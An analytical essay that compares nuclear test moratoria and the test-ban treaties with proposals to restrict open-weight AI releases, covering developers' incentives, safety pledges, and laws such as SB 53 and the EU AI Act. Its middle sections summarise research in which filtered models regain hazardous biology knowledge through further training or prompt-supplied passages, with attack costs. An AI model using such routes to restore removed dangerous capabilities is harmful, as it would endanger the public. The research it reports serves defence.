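Both superpowers were testing less before either declared its final moratorium. Soviet tests fell from 16 in 1988 to seven in 1989 and one in 1990, while American tests fell from 15 to eight over the same period. The great majority of tests were done to develop weapons or study their effects, according to the Arms Control Association, and new designs were less urgent after the Cold War ended.

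Testing had also become more difficult politically. The protests in Kazakhstan led to the closure of Semipalatinsk, Moscow's main test site, in 1991, although Moscow still had another on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Britain had conducted all its tests since 1962 jointly with the United States in Nevada, so an American halt stopped British testing too.

In Washington, supporters of nuclear testing turned to arguments about safety. In *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992), an account of a House of Representatives vote, the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, complained that the main reason given for testing had "abruptly shifted" from staying ahead of the Soviets to making warheads safer. It thought existing designs were already safe against an accidental nuclear explosion.

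The Senate debated the question on 3 August 1992. The Congressional Record gives the text of an amendment introduced by Mark Hatfield of Oregon, which would stop all tests until July 1993 and then allow at most 15 before a permanent halt on 30 September 1996. Nearly all 15 would have to be tests of warheads fitted with a modern safety feature, such as high explosive that is very hard to set off by accident or a plutonium core that can withstand a fire. Within that limit, the president could order one reliability test in each reporting period if he certified that it was vital and Congress did not object.

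J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana argued that most American warheads lacked these features and that adding them required tests. He entered official summaries of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons into the record. None had caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but two had scattered nuclear material over a wide area. Johnston also cited the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which wanted to develop warheads that kept the plutonium and the explosive apart until after launch.

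The amendment passed by 68 votes to 26 (League of Conservation Voters, *1992 Scorecard Vote*, 1992). The clause that became law banned American tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date (*50 U.S.C. § 2530*, notes).

Later events suggest that the need was weaker than Johnston thought. The United States never carried out any of the 15 tests, because President Clinton extended the moratorium. India and Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 met the condition for lifting the legal ban, but the United States still did not test, so its restraint can't have depended on the statute alone.

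### Keeping warheads without testing them

Stockpile stewardship replaced many of the nuclear tests the American government had given up. Scientists combine inspections, experiments and simulations with data from past tests, and engineers refurbish or replace deteriorating weapon parts.

Confidence in a warhead depends on its margin, which is how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and on how far that estimate might be wrong. A warhead whose margin is large relative to this uncertainty can tolerate some ageing. Better experiments reduce the uncertainty, and some repairs increase the margin.

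Many senators doubted that this would be enough. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority needed for ratification. Opponents were not convinced that warheads would stay reliable for decades without tests, and they worried that other countries could test secretly. Stewardship was only a few years old and had little record to reassure them.

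The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reviewed both doubts for the US National Academies. It judged that the United States could keep its stockpile safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without nuclear tests. It also found that life-extension programmes had worked and that the technical capabilities for maintaining warheads were better than the Academies had expected in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which supports the treaty, stresses that stewardship and monitoring had both turned out better than people expected in 1999.

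The National Research Council made its judgement conditional on funding and political commitment. Inspections had not recently supplied the data future assessments would need, some production facilities were 50 years old, and a shrinking share of the weapons budget was going to technical work. Replacing tests therefore required continued spending. Some defence specialists remained unconvinced. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a transcript of an April 2012 discussion, records three of them debating the technical and strategic questions they thought the review had left open.

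Past tests also affect how much a state can do without new ones. The National Research Council found that the established nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons within the range of designs they had already tested. It also found that Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside that range without several multi-kiloton tests, which monitors would probably detect.

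Many American specialists opposed President Trump's threat to resume testing because, like Rusten, they expected rivals to catch up (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* names both China and North Korea as likely beneficiaries of renewed testing. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that a country deters better if it knows its weapons work. But the tests that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, described are a form of stewardship, because they would exercise everything except the nuclear explosion itself.

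### How a ban can change the need

Self-interest explains the American and Russian halts better than it explains China's. China stopped after 45 tests, and India and Pakistan stopped after far fewer, so each could still learn a great deal from testing. They may have decided that their existing weapons were good enough to deter an attack. If so, their need for tests depended on what they wanted their weapons for, as well as on how much they still had to learn.

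Norms can influence whether a government thinks it needs to test. According to the Stimson Center, a norm against testing has largely replaced the practice since the mid-1990s. Once a government expects a test to damage its reputation, its laboratories have a reason to choose designs that don't need one. Livermore's accident-proof warhead may be an example. In 1992 the laboratory presented it as a requirement for the next century, but no tests followed, and the government settled for improvements it could make without testing.

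The order of events also supports this argument, because the United States stopped testing in 1992 and developed much of its stewardship programme afterwards. The ban gave it a reason to fund substitutes for testing, and better substitutes made the ban easier to keep. A government that waited for a perfect substitute before agreeing to stop might never have funded one.

### Why developers publish weights

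A nuclear test gave a state knowledge for building weapons, so the state could look for another way to get that knowledge. For an open-weight developer, the release is often the product itself or the way to win users. This contrast is a reconstruction, but it points to a serious difficulty for a ban on releases. A developer that relies on releases would have to replace the customers and attention they bring, and better testing equipment would not help with that.

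Adoption is probably the most important reason to publish weights. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, about 2.6 times the total for Meta's models. Generous licences help adoption. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share of the text processed rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at times in 2025.

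Price is a large part of why newcomers release open weights. Any hosting company can then sell the model cheaply, which helps the newcomer win customers from a better-known closed developer. The newcomer may get no payment from those hosts, but it can gain a reputation, customers for support and business for its own servers. Alibaba, for example, releases open-weight models and sells cloud computing.

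Developers have different goals. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025. One was a small model apparently designed to balance cost and performance, another came from a company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a third came from a company whose stated mission was to make the most advanced models open. The third company would probably find a ban hardest to accept, because withholding its best model would contradict its stated mission.

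Governments may also have their own reasons to want releases. The Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes open weights as a way for Chinese AI to reach other countries without an export licence. In July 2026 representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. Important projects abroad already build on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received some government funding and launched as Japan's largest model, uses DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Qwen.

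Support for open weights varies within the Chinese government, however. Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, while other parts of the government are attaching compliance requirements to it. Developers also have less reason than states to seek influence abroad, unless the state rewards them for it.

Nuclear states had less need to test as they accumulated data, but AI developers' need to release models may not fall in the same way. Each test added to knowledge that the state could keep using, and scientists learned less from the thousandth American test than from the tenth. A released model loses much of its appeal when a better one appears, so its developer has to release again to keep its users. A company's tenth release may therefore matter as much to its business as its first.

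But developers with a strong hosted business often do without releasing their weights. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. This suggests that the need to publish depends on a company's market position. If today's open-weight developers won enough paying customers for hosted access, some might stop publishing their best models even without a ban. Those that publish on principle, or with a government's support, would have less reason to stop.

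### Hosted, delayed and smaller releases

Offering hosted access instead of publishing weights works well for a company that wants revenue and has enough computing power to serve its customers, but poorly for a developer short of chips, which may rely on other companies to run its model. Many users would also object to losing the privacy and independence that published weights give them.

A developer could instead sell hosted access first and publish the weights later. This would preserve some of the benefits of openness and give defenders time to prepare. But the delay would hurt a newcomer, because a model a few months old may no longer attract attention. It would also offer little protection against an ability that remained dangerous after the delay, such as help with making a virus.

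Smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are already a common compromise and are in demand. Özcan and colleagues found that the largest of the ten most downloaded text models was roughly 400 times the size of the smallest. A ban with a high size threshold would leave many users of smaller models unaffected, though size is only a rough guide to danger.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers open a model further only after showing that they can control the risks. This could combine all three substitutes. It would work best for developers that want many users and care little about how those users get access. A company competing to have the strongest open model would have a reason to skip the intermediate steps.

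### Models trained without hazardous knowledge

A developer could also publish a capable model that never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on an ordinary collection of text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

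The filter has two stages. It first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which an AI model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of the terms pass. A small AI classifier then checks the rest and rejects those it classifies as hazardous. In the researchers' main training data, about 92 per cent of documents passed the first stage, leaving about 8 per cent for the classifier. The classifier used less than one per cent as much computing as the training.

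The researchers used stricter versions of this method for their models. Their strongest filter removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the main collection and 9.4 per cent of the text used in the final stage of training. A weaker filter used the classifier only in that final stage. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They then measured knowledge with questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions themselves are fairly harmless, so they serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a version of the test that did not show all the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

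Resistance to later training was the more important result for open weights. The team trained the models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such method, circuit-breaking, but did not restore the knowledge to the filtered models.

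This is still a modest barrier for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip-hour. Data may be a bigger obstacle. Assembling the documents and questions for the original research reportedly cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting truly dangerous material could be harder. They do not know how much of it an attacker would need.

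The filter also failed when the researchers simply put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine might therefore find and use information it had never learned. Adding circuit-breaking helped, but no combination of defences held when the researchers trained the models further and then supplied the information in the prompt. Training models on deliberately false biology did not help, and in some tests it raised their scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

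The models were much smaller and weaker than the leading open-weight ones. Mistral's Large 4 has roughly 145 times as many weights, about a trillion. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related subjects. Filtering may also be less useful for preventing cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

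Other researchers have tried to improve on their method. Removing whole documents can also discard useful text, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to confine unwanted knowledge to particular parts of a model that the developer can then remove. Its experiments used models of at most 254 million weights, with Spanish and biology articles standing in for dangerous material. The researchers expect that a prompt could still supply the removed information to their models, as it can with document filtering.

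Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by suppressing knowledge during training, alternating ordinary steps with steps that made the model worse at predicting unwanted text. They used medical text as a substitute for dangerous material. With suppression, a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at other text, but this trade-off improved as models got larger. That is encouraging, although a model with a billion weights is still very small.

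### A permitted form of release

Releasing models with dangerous knowledge filtered out is the closest equivalent to testing underground, since developers could keep publishing while sparing other people some of the danger. This comparison is an interpretation. Underground testing worked as a compromise because rock could contain most of the fallout that worried the public while still letting testers collect the data they wanted. Filtering would work equally well only if dangerous knowledge were easy to separate from what ordinary users want, which seems more likely for some areas of biology than for programming.

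An underground test can vent radioactive material, and an attacker may teach a filtered model what its developer left out. Venting from one test doesn't cause later tests to vent, but one person who restores a model's dangerous knowledge can publish the altered weights for everyone. A filtered release would therefore need to withstand the best-equipped attacker willing to share those weights.

The United States had plenty of experience with underground testing when it signed the PTBT, but few developers have shown that they can train a leading open-weight model that lacks hazardous knowledge. A company that has already trained a model on unfiltered text would have to train again or rely on weaker methods applied afterwards, so a rule requiring filtering would need to apply before developers start training.

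The PTBT also shows the risk of accepting a partial substitute, since weapons development continued through underground tests for another three decades. A rule that permitted filtered models might still let developers compete to release ever more capable ones, including some with dangerous abilities that the filter did not cover. But developers might accept such a rule sooner than a complete ban, because it would restrict them much less.

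### Finding out what developers need

Experiments could show whether filtered models are an adequate substitute. A developer could train a much larger one and let outside teams attack it with search tools, specialist data and realistic budgets. If it still lacked the dangerous knowledge, companies could compare it with similar unfiltered models in their own work. If they found it just as useful, developers would have little commercial reason to keep publishing unfiltered models.

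Developers' choices will also provide evidence of why they publish their models. If open-weight companies keep their best models closed as their hosted businesses grow, the need to publish is mainly commercial, and better ways to earn money could reduce it. If they keep publishing when hosted access would pay better, ideals or government policy probably matter more, and governments would have to change what they reward.

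The explanation for nuclear restraint can still be checked too. The National Research Council thought China could not confidently deploy a warhead outside the range of its past tests without detectable explosions. If China wanted such a warhead but gave it up to avoid testing, something other than a lack of need would be restraining it. If it tested as soon as it wanted one, the case for self-interest would be much stronger.

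## Do promises and public disapproval bind without a court or a penalty?

North Korea is the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, although the CTBT is not in force and no court can punish a state that tests. India and Pakistan have not signed the treaty. Supporters of the test ban credit a norm, a shared expectation that governments follow because others would condemn them for breaking it. They argue that disapproval began with the fallout scare of the 1950s and grew until testing seemed unacceptable for any respectable government. A lack of need to test could also explain much of this restraint, so the most useful evidence comes from times when a government wanted to test and the public objected.

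### How fallout became a public issue

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was about fifteen megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat some 85 miles away. The crew fell ill and one of them died. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, Burr and Montford (2003) write that radiation certainly played a role in his death.

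The American and Japanese governments tried to calm the public but alarmed it further. According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, Japanese officials checked tuna against the strictest available standards to reassure shoppers, found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic. Housewives led much of the protest movement that followed. The nuclear powers already knew fallout travelled around the world, because they had secretly tracked it for military purposes.

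Campaigners in other countries later began to take their own measurements. The best known effort was the Baby Tooth Survey, which a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis started in 1958 to look for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear fission that the body treats like calcium. Strontium-90 from fallout settled on pasture and passed into cows' milk, and some of it ended up in the teeth of children who drank it. The strontium-90 in a baby tooth therefore reflected what the child had absorbed while the tooth was forming.

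Volunteers collected the teeth through schools, and each child who gave one received a badge. Researchers at Washington University crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity with a counter shielded by steel from an old battleship. By its end, the survey had more than 300,000 teeth.

The survey found large increases in strontium-90 in children's teeth, though the figures depend on the years compared. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that in 1963 the researchers announced a thirty-fold rise since 1951. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The Becker Medical Library at Washington University gives a hundred-fold rise for births between 1945 and 1965, and says the level rose and fell with the bomb tests.

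These results showed that children had absorbed fallout, but not that it had made them ill. The survey did not follow the children's health, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand* points out. Evidence on health came much later and is less certain. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

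### How far the campaigns moved governments

By the late 1950s opposition to testing was widespread. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) launched in 1957 with newspaper advertisements calling on all countries to stop testing immediately. The moratorium began in 1958, and by late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted it to continue, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984).

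Wittner argues in *Looking Back* that the concern SANE and similar groups helped to create was a key factor behind the moratorium. He has also credited public pressure with Kennedy's signing of the PTBT, according to the Wilson Center. American records show that officials felt this pressure. In May 1954 President Eisenhower told his advisers that a moratorium would improve the country's image, because "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The following year, in a memo quoted by PeaceVoice, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described popular and diplomatic pressure for arms limits as very hard to resist.

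But Eisenhower then waited four years. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. In 1958 his new science advisers argued for limiting tests and monitoring the limits, and the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests. *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* concludes that Eisenhower strongly wanted a ban himself. If so, public opinion may mainly have helped him do what he already favoured. *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy* describes how activists can have this effect by making it harder to maintain a consensus behind existing policy when officials already disagree.

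The tooth survey's influence is easy to exaggerate. Eisenhower announced his testing halt in August 1958, and the survey's laboratory did not start work until 1961, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to the halt. The survey could have influenced the PTBT, since the researchers announced their thirty-fold figure in 1963, but Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. Burr and Montford consider the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, one of his central concerns.

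Wittner's best example of a private citizen's influence is Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and met Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962 and six the following April. He also proposed and helped draft the speech Kennedy used to revive the negotiations. But both leaders already wanted a treaty, and few campaigners have that kind of access.

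Events after 1963 suggest that the public objected to fallout far more than to testing. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 attended. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* is sympathetic to the campaigners, but it also says that pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major concern.

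Higuchi's explanation fits this history best. American opponents of arms control developed underground testing to contain fallout without giving up tests. He argues that this technique and the new norm against fallout together made the PTBT possible. The three governments changed how they tested in response to disapproval, but they kept testing.

Within those limits, the norm has lasted. Higuchi notes that no newly declared nuclear state has tested in the atmosphere. India and Pakistan had joined the PTBT before their first tests, so its legal force might explain why they did not. North Korea never joined. In September 2017 its foreign minister raised the possibility of a hydrogen bomb test over the Pacific, but none followed. North Korea may have held back because of the norm, or only because it feared how the United States would respond.

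### France's promise and the court

France continued testing in the atmosphere after 1963, at Mururoa atoll in French Polynesia. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the case continued. France went ahead with a series of tests that summer and another in 1974.

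In 1974, however, French leaders began to say that the atmospheric tests were ending. A presidential statement on 8 June said that France would be ready to move testing underground after that summer's series. Two days later, the French embassy in New Zealand said that the coming tests would be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events". President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing repeated the promise without that qualification at a press conference in July. His defence minister also left it out in October, and confirmed the omission when asked.

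Australia's attorney-general objected that France's plan to test underground was different from a promise never to test in the atmosphere again. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that France's statements had legally bound it to end its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. Australia had therefore obtained what it wanted, and the Court did not need to decide whether the tests had been lawful. It reached the same result in New Zealand's case.

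The Court said that a state can bind itself by a public declaration, spoken or written, if it intends to be bound. Nobody has to offer anything in return, accept the promise or even reply to it. Judges look for the intention in the words and the circumstances, and should interpret a statement narrowly if it limits the state's freedom. The obligation rests on good faith, because other governments may rely on the promise.

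The most important statements came from the president, who could speak for France. The Court also held that France couldn't simply change its mind, because the promise did not rest on an implied "arbitrary power of reconsideration". If it did, Australia could ask the Court to examine the situation again, even though France had since withdrawn from the treaty on which the Court's jurisdiction partly depended.

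The judgment made a promise binding without a treaty, but it doesn't show that courts can stop a government from testing. France had ignored the Court's order in 1973, and it gave up atmospheric tests once its scientists were ready to test underground. *Word Made Law*, an article on the two judgments, argues that the Court chose not to confront whether the tests were illegal, and that France might well have ignored a ruling against it. The judges may have obtained the strongest obligation that France would respect. France never tested in the atmosphere again, but it carried out well over a hundred more tests underground.

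### The French tests of 1995–96

France began a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992. In May 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, France joined the other nuclear powers in promising "utmost restraint" over tests, as The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events* records. On 13 June, the newly elected president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight tests.

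New Zealand went back to the Court in August under the provision for reopening the case. On 22 September the judges dismissed its request by 12 votes to three. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995), the request did not fall within that provision because the 1974 judgment concerned tests in the atmosphere and the new ones were underground. Kelly reported for Reuter that New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, called the grounds purely technical. The French foreign minister said the only winner was "good sense".

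The ruling shows that a binding promise covers little beyond its exact words. The May 1995 promise of "utmost restraint" applied more directly to the tests France now planned, but it was so vague that France could claim a short final series complied with it.

By then France had already begun testing. After the first explosion, on 5 September, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal. Consumers in several countries boycotted French wine and other products, and the French navy seized Greenpeace ships that tried to reach the test area. Chirac did not give way, but he stopped after six tests instead of eight and announced the end of the programme on 29 January 1996, two days after the last explosion.

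It's unclear how much the protests had to do with this. Chirac said that France now had what it needed, and the series had always been meant as the last. A government that expects more protests might also decide that two more tests aren't worth the trouble. In March 1996 France signed the protocols to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty. It signed the CTBT in September, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its test site. Rauf (2025) writes in *Is a Critical Pillar of the Global Nuclear Arms Control Architecture About to Crumble?* that no other nuclear-weapon state has verifiably decommissioned its test sites.

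Public disapproval therefore failed to prevent France's test series, but it made the tests more politically damaging and gave Chirac a reason to finish quickly and make the halt convincing afterwards. A developer that behaved the same way would still have published six dangerous models before stopping.

### The norm since 1996

Many governments still endorse the test ban. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, reports that many delegations at a September 2025 conference on the CTBT said the treaty had strengthened the stigma around testing. Many also said that moratoria could not replace a binding ban. But El Salvador's delegate asked what message governments were sending when speakers addressed an almost empty room.

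A more serious challenge came the following month. On 31 October, two days after President Trump's post about testing, a UN General Assembly committee voted on its annual resolution supporting the CTBT. Rauf reports that 172 countries voted in favour and only the United States voted against. According to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), the American delegation said it was not pursuing ratification and could not support calls for the treaty's entry into force.

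The vote shows that the norm has very broad support, but also that this support did not persuade the United States to join the majority. It is weaker evidence about whether governments will test. The George W. Bush administration also voted against such resolutions in the 2000s but did not test. No government tested in the year after the vote either, though the United States and Russia have reasons for restraint other than the norm.

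International law gives the norm some support while the CTBT is not in force. A state that has signed a treaty must normally avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States, Russia and China have all signed the CTBT, so a test by any of them would probably breach this duty. Washington's statement that it is "not currently" pursuing ratification does not seem definite enough to end the duty.

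The moratoria are weaker promises. By the Court's standard, a government could bind itself with an unconditional public pledge never to test, but most governments still allow themselves to test in some circumstances. Russia has said that it will test if the United States does, and a court probably wouldn't read that as an unconditional promise.

Disapproval also depends on who has broken the rule. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira describe how this affected preparations for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The European Union wanted governments to express regret that Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the CTBT. The non-aligned countries were reluctant to criticise Russia, and would certainly not condemn China on the basis of American claims. They were willing to condemn moves towards resuming tests, but in language aimed at the United States, and European governments would hesitate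 to support that language. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira thought it impossible that the conference would name particular states.

The norm against testing is therefore strongest when a test is unmistakable and the tester has few allies. North Korea met both conditions and still tested six times. The norm probably gives governments that care more about their reputation another reason not to run a test they have little need for. There is no clear case since 1996 of disapproval alone stopping a government that badly wanted to test, though such cases would be hard to find, because a government that gives up the idea early has no reason to announce it.

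### What developers have promised

AI developers have made several public promises that resemble moratoria. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

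The wording is stronger than France's "utmost restraint", and deployment includes publishing weights. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. By the end of 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had counted only twelve companies with published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai, two of the signatories that publish leading open-weight models, were not among them.

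Public criticism has had little visible effect. In August 2025 TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The model stayed on the market, and the company faced no penalty.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta classes a model as high risk if it would significantly help somebody carry out one of the catastrophic attacks that the framework describes. Meta says that it will not release such a model until it has reduced the risk, and that it will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack. A model that merely matches one already available might not meet the "uniquely enable" condition.

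In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry association in China. They agreed to test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to withhold a model above a risk threshold, so other companies have little to hold them to when they release one.

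Without a shared standard for releases, outsiders can only take a company's word that a model is safe, as Özcan and colleagues write, and the company can later go back on its word. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its leading models, so the pledge was about training and hosted access. Its withdrawal is still a warning for any agreement on releases, because a company known for its concern about safety had found an unconditional promise too hard to keep while its competitors moved ahead.

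### When a company's statement is enforceable

The Court's doctrine would not have bound Anthropic to its promise, because the doctrine covers declarations by states and only states can be parties to cases before the Court. Even if judges applied the same test to companies, many corporate pledges would probably fail it.

| What the Court considered | France in 1974 | A typical developer's pledge |
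|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Statements to the press and the UN | Published on the company's website |
| Authority | The president and his ministers | The company's leadership |
| Terms | This series of atmospheric tests is the last | The company defines the threshold and applies it |
| Intention to be bound | Judges found it in the words and circumstances | The company usually keeps the right to revise its policy |

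A government could legally bind itself by publicly promising to stop its companies from publishing models above a stated threshold. Other governments might then be entitled to rely on that promise. Enforcing it would be harder, because neither the United States nor China accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance.

Domestic law can do more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for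 each violation.

SB 53 turns a voluntary framework into a legal duty, but the company still writes most of the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In 1974, the International Court of Justice denied France this kind of freedom to revise its promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Some developers of leading open-weight models may also fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for those above it.

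Consumer law works in a similar way. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers about anything likely to affect their choices. A company that falsely claimed to have tested a model for dangerous abilities might face action from the Federal Trade Commission. But if it openly withdrew a promise before releasing the model, it would be hard to show that the company had deceived anyone. The people most at risk from a dangerous release may also never have been its customers.

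The EU's AI Act applies to companies regardless of what they have promised. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its other rules, but not from these. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to three per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, though that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

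These laws could make companies more careful about what they promise. If a firm threshold is enforceable, a company's lawyer may advise it to choose a vague one. California's approach helps expose companies that break their promises, but a government that wanted to prevent particular releases would have to set the threshold itself.

### Could people see the harm from a release?

Campaigners against fallout had unusually good evidence. Strontium-90 comes from nuclear fission and hardly occurs in nature, so finding it in a tooth pointed to bomb tests. The tests left traces even in countries far from any test site. *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* measured plutonium in the baby teeth of Swiss children. Levels were highest in some children born in the mid-1950s and too low to measure reliably in one born in 1986.

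Nobody could tell from a contaminated tooth which country's bomb was responsible, but this mattered less than it might have because campaigners wanted every country to stop testing. Most open-weight releases do no serious harm, so the public would need to know which model had caused harm before it could blame a release.

A cyberattack leaves no equivalent of the strontium-90 from nuclear tests that would link it to an open model, because working attack code looks much the same whether its author used an open model, a closed one or none. Investigators who seized an attacker's computer could compare the model on it with published weights, but they would first have to find the attacker. A model's help with a biological weapon would be even harder to trace, because the attacker could delete the model long before using the weapon.

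Misuse is easier to connect to hosted models, because their developers can examine what users do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models in attacks on about thirty organisations. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make such a report about people who run the model privately. The public record could therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, even if criminals used open models more.

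The tooth survey suggests a way around part of this problem. It measured how much fallout children had absorbed, without requiring proof that they were ill. A public body could likewise track what anyone can do with the best downloadable model, using the same tasks and budget each time. Epoch AI's figure of about $1,000 for each working Firefox attack would be a good starting point. If the price fell to $10 within a year, people without technical training could understand the change.

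Parents in St. Louis learned that their own children's bodies contained fallout from nuclear tests. The falling cost of carrying out an attack is more abstract, and companies could answer that defenders benefit from it too. A measure of that cost might influence regulators well before it caused a public outcry.

Özcan and colleagues think the danger may become clear only after a major misuse, which could quickly turn opinion against open models altogether. The Lucky Dragon incident had a similar effect on opinion about testing, but the PTBT did not follow for another nine years. Strontium-90 in children's teeth fell after the atmospheric tests stopped, but if governments waited for a disaster before restricting releases, the model that caused it would still be available.

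## Can a ban work when some developers stay outside it?

A ban can fail even if every member obeys it, because countries or companies that never joined can still do what it forbids. The two nuclear test bans treated holdouts differently. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, once the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it, and other countries could choose whether to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it.

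### France and China outside the PTBT

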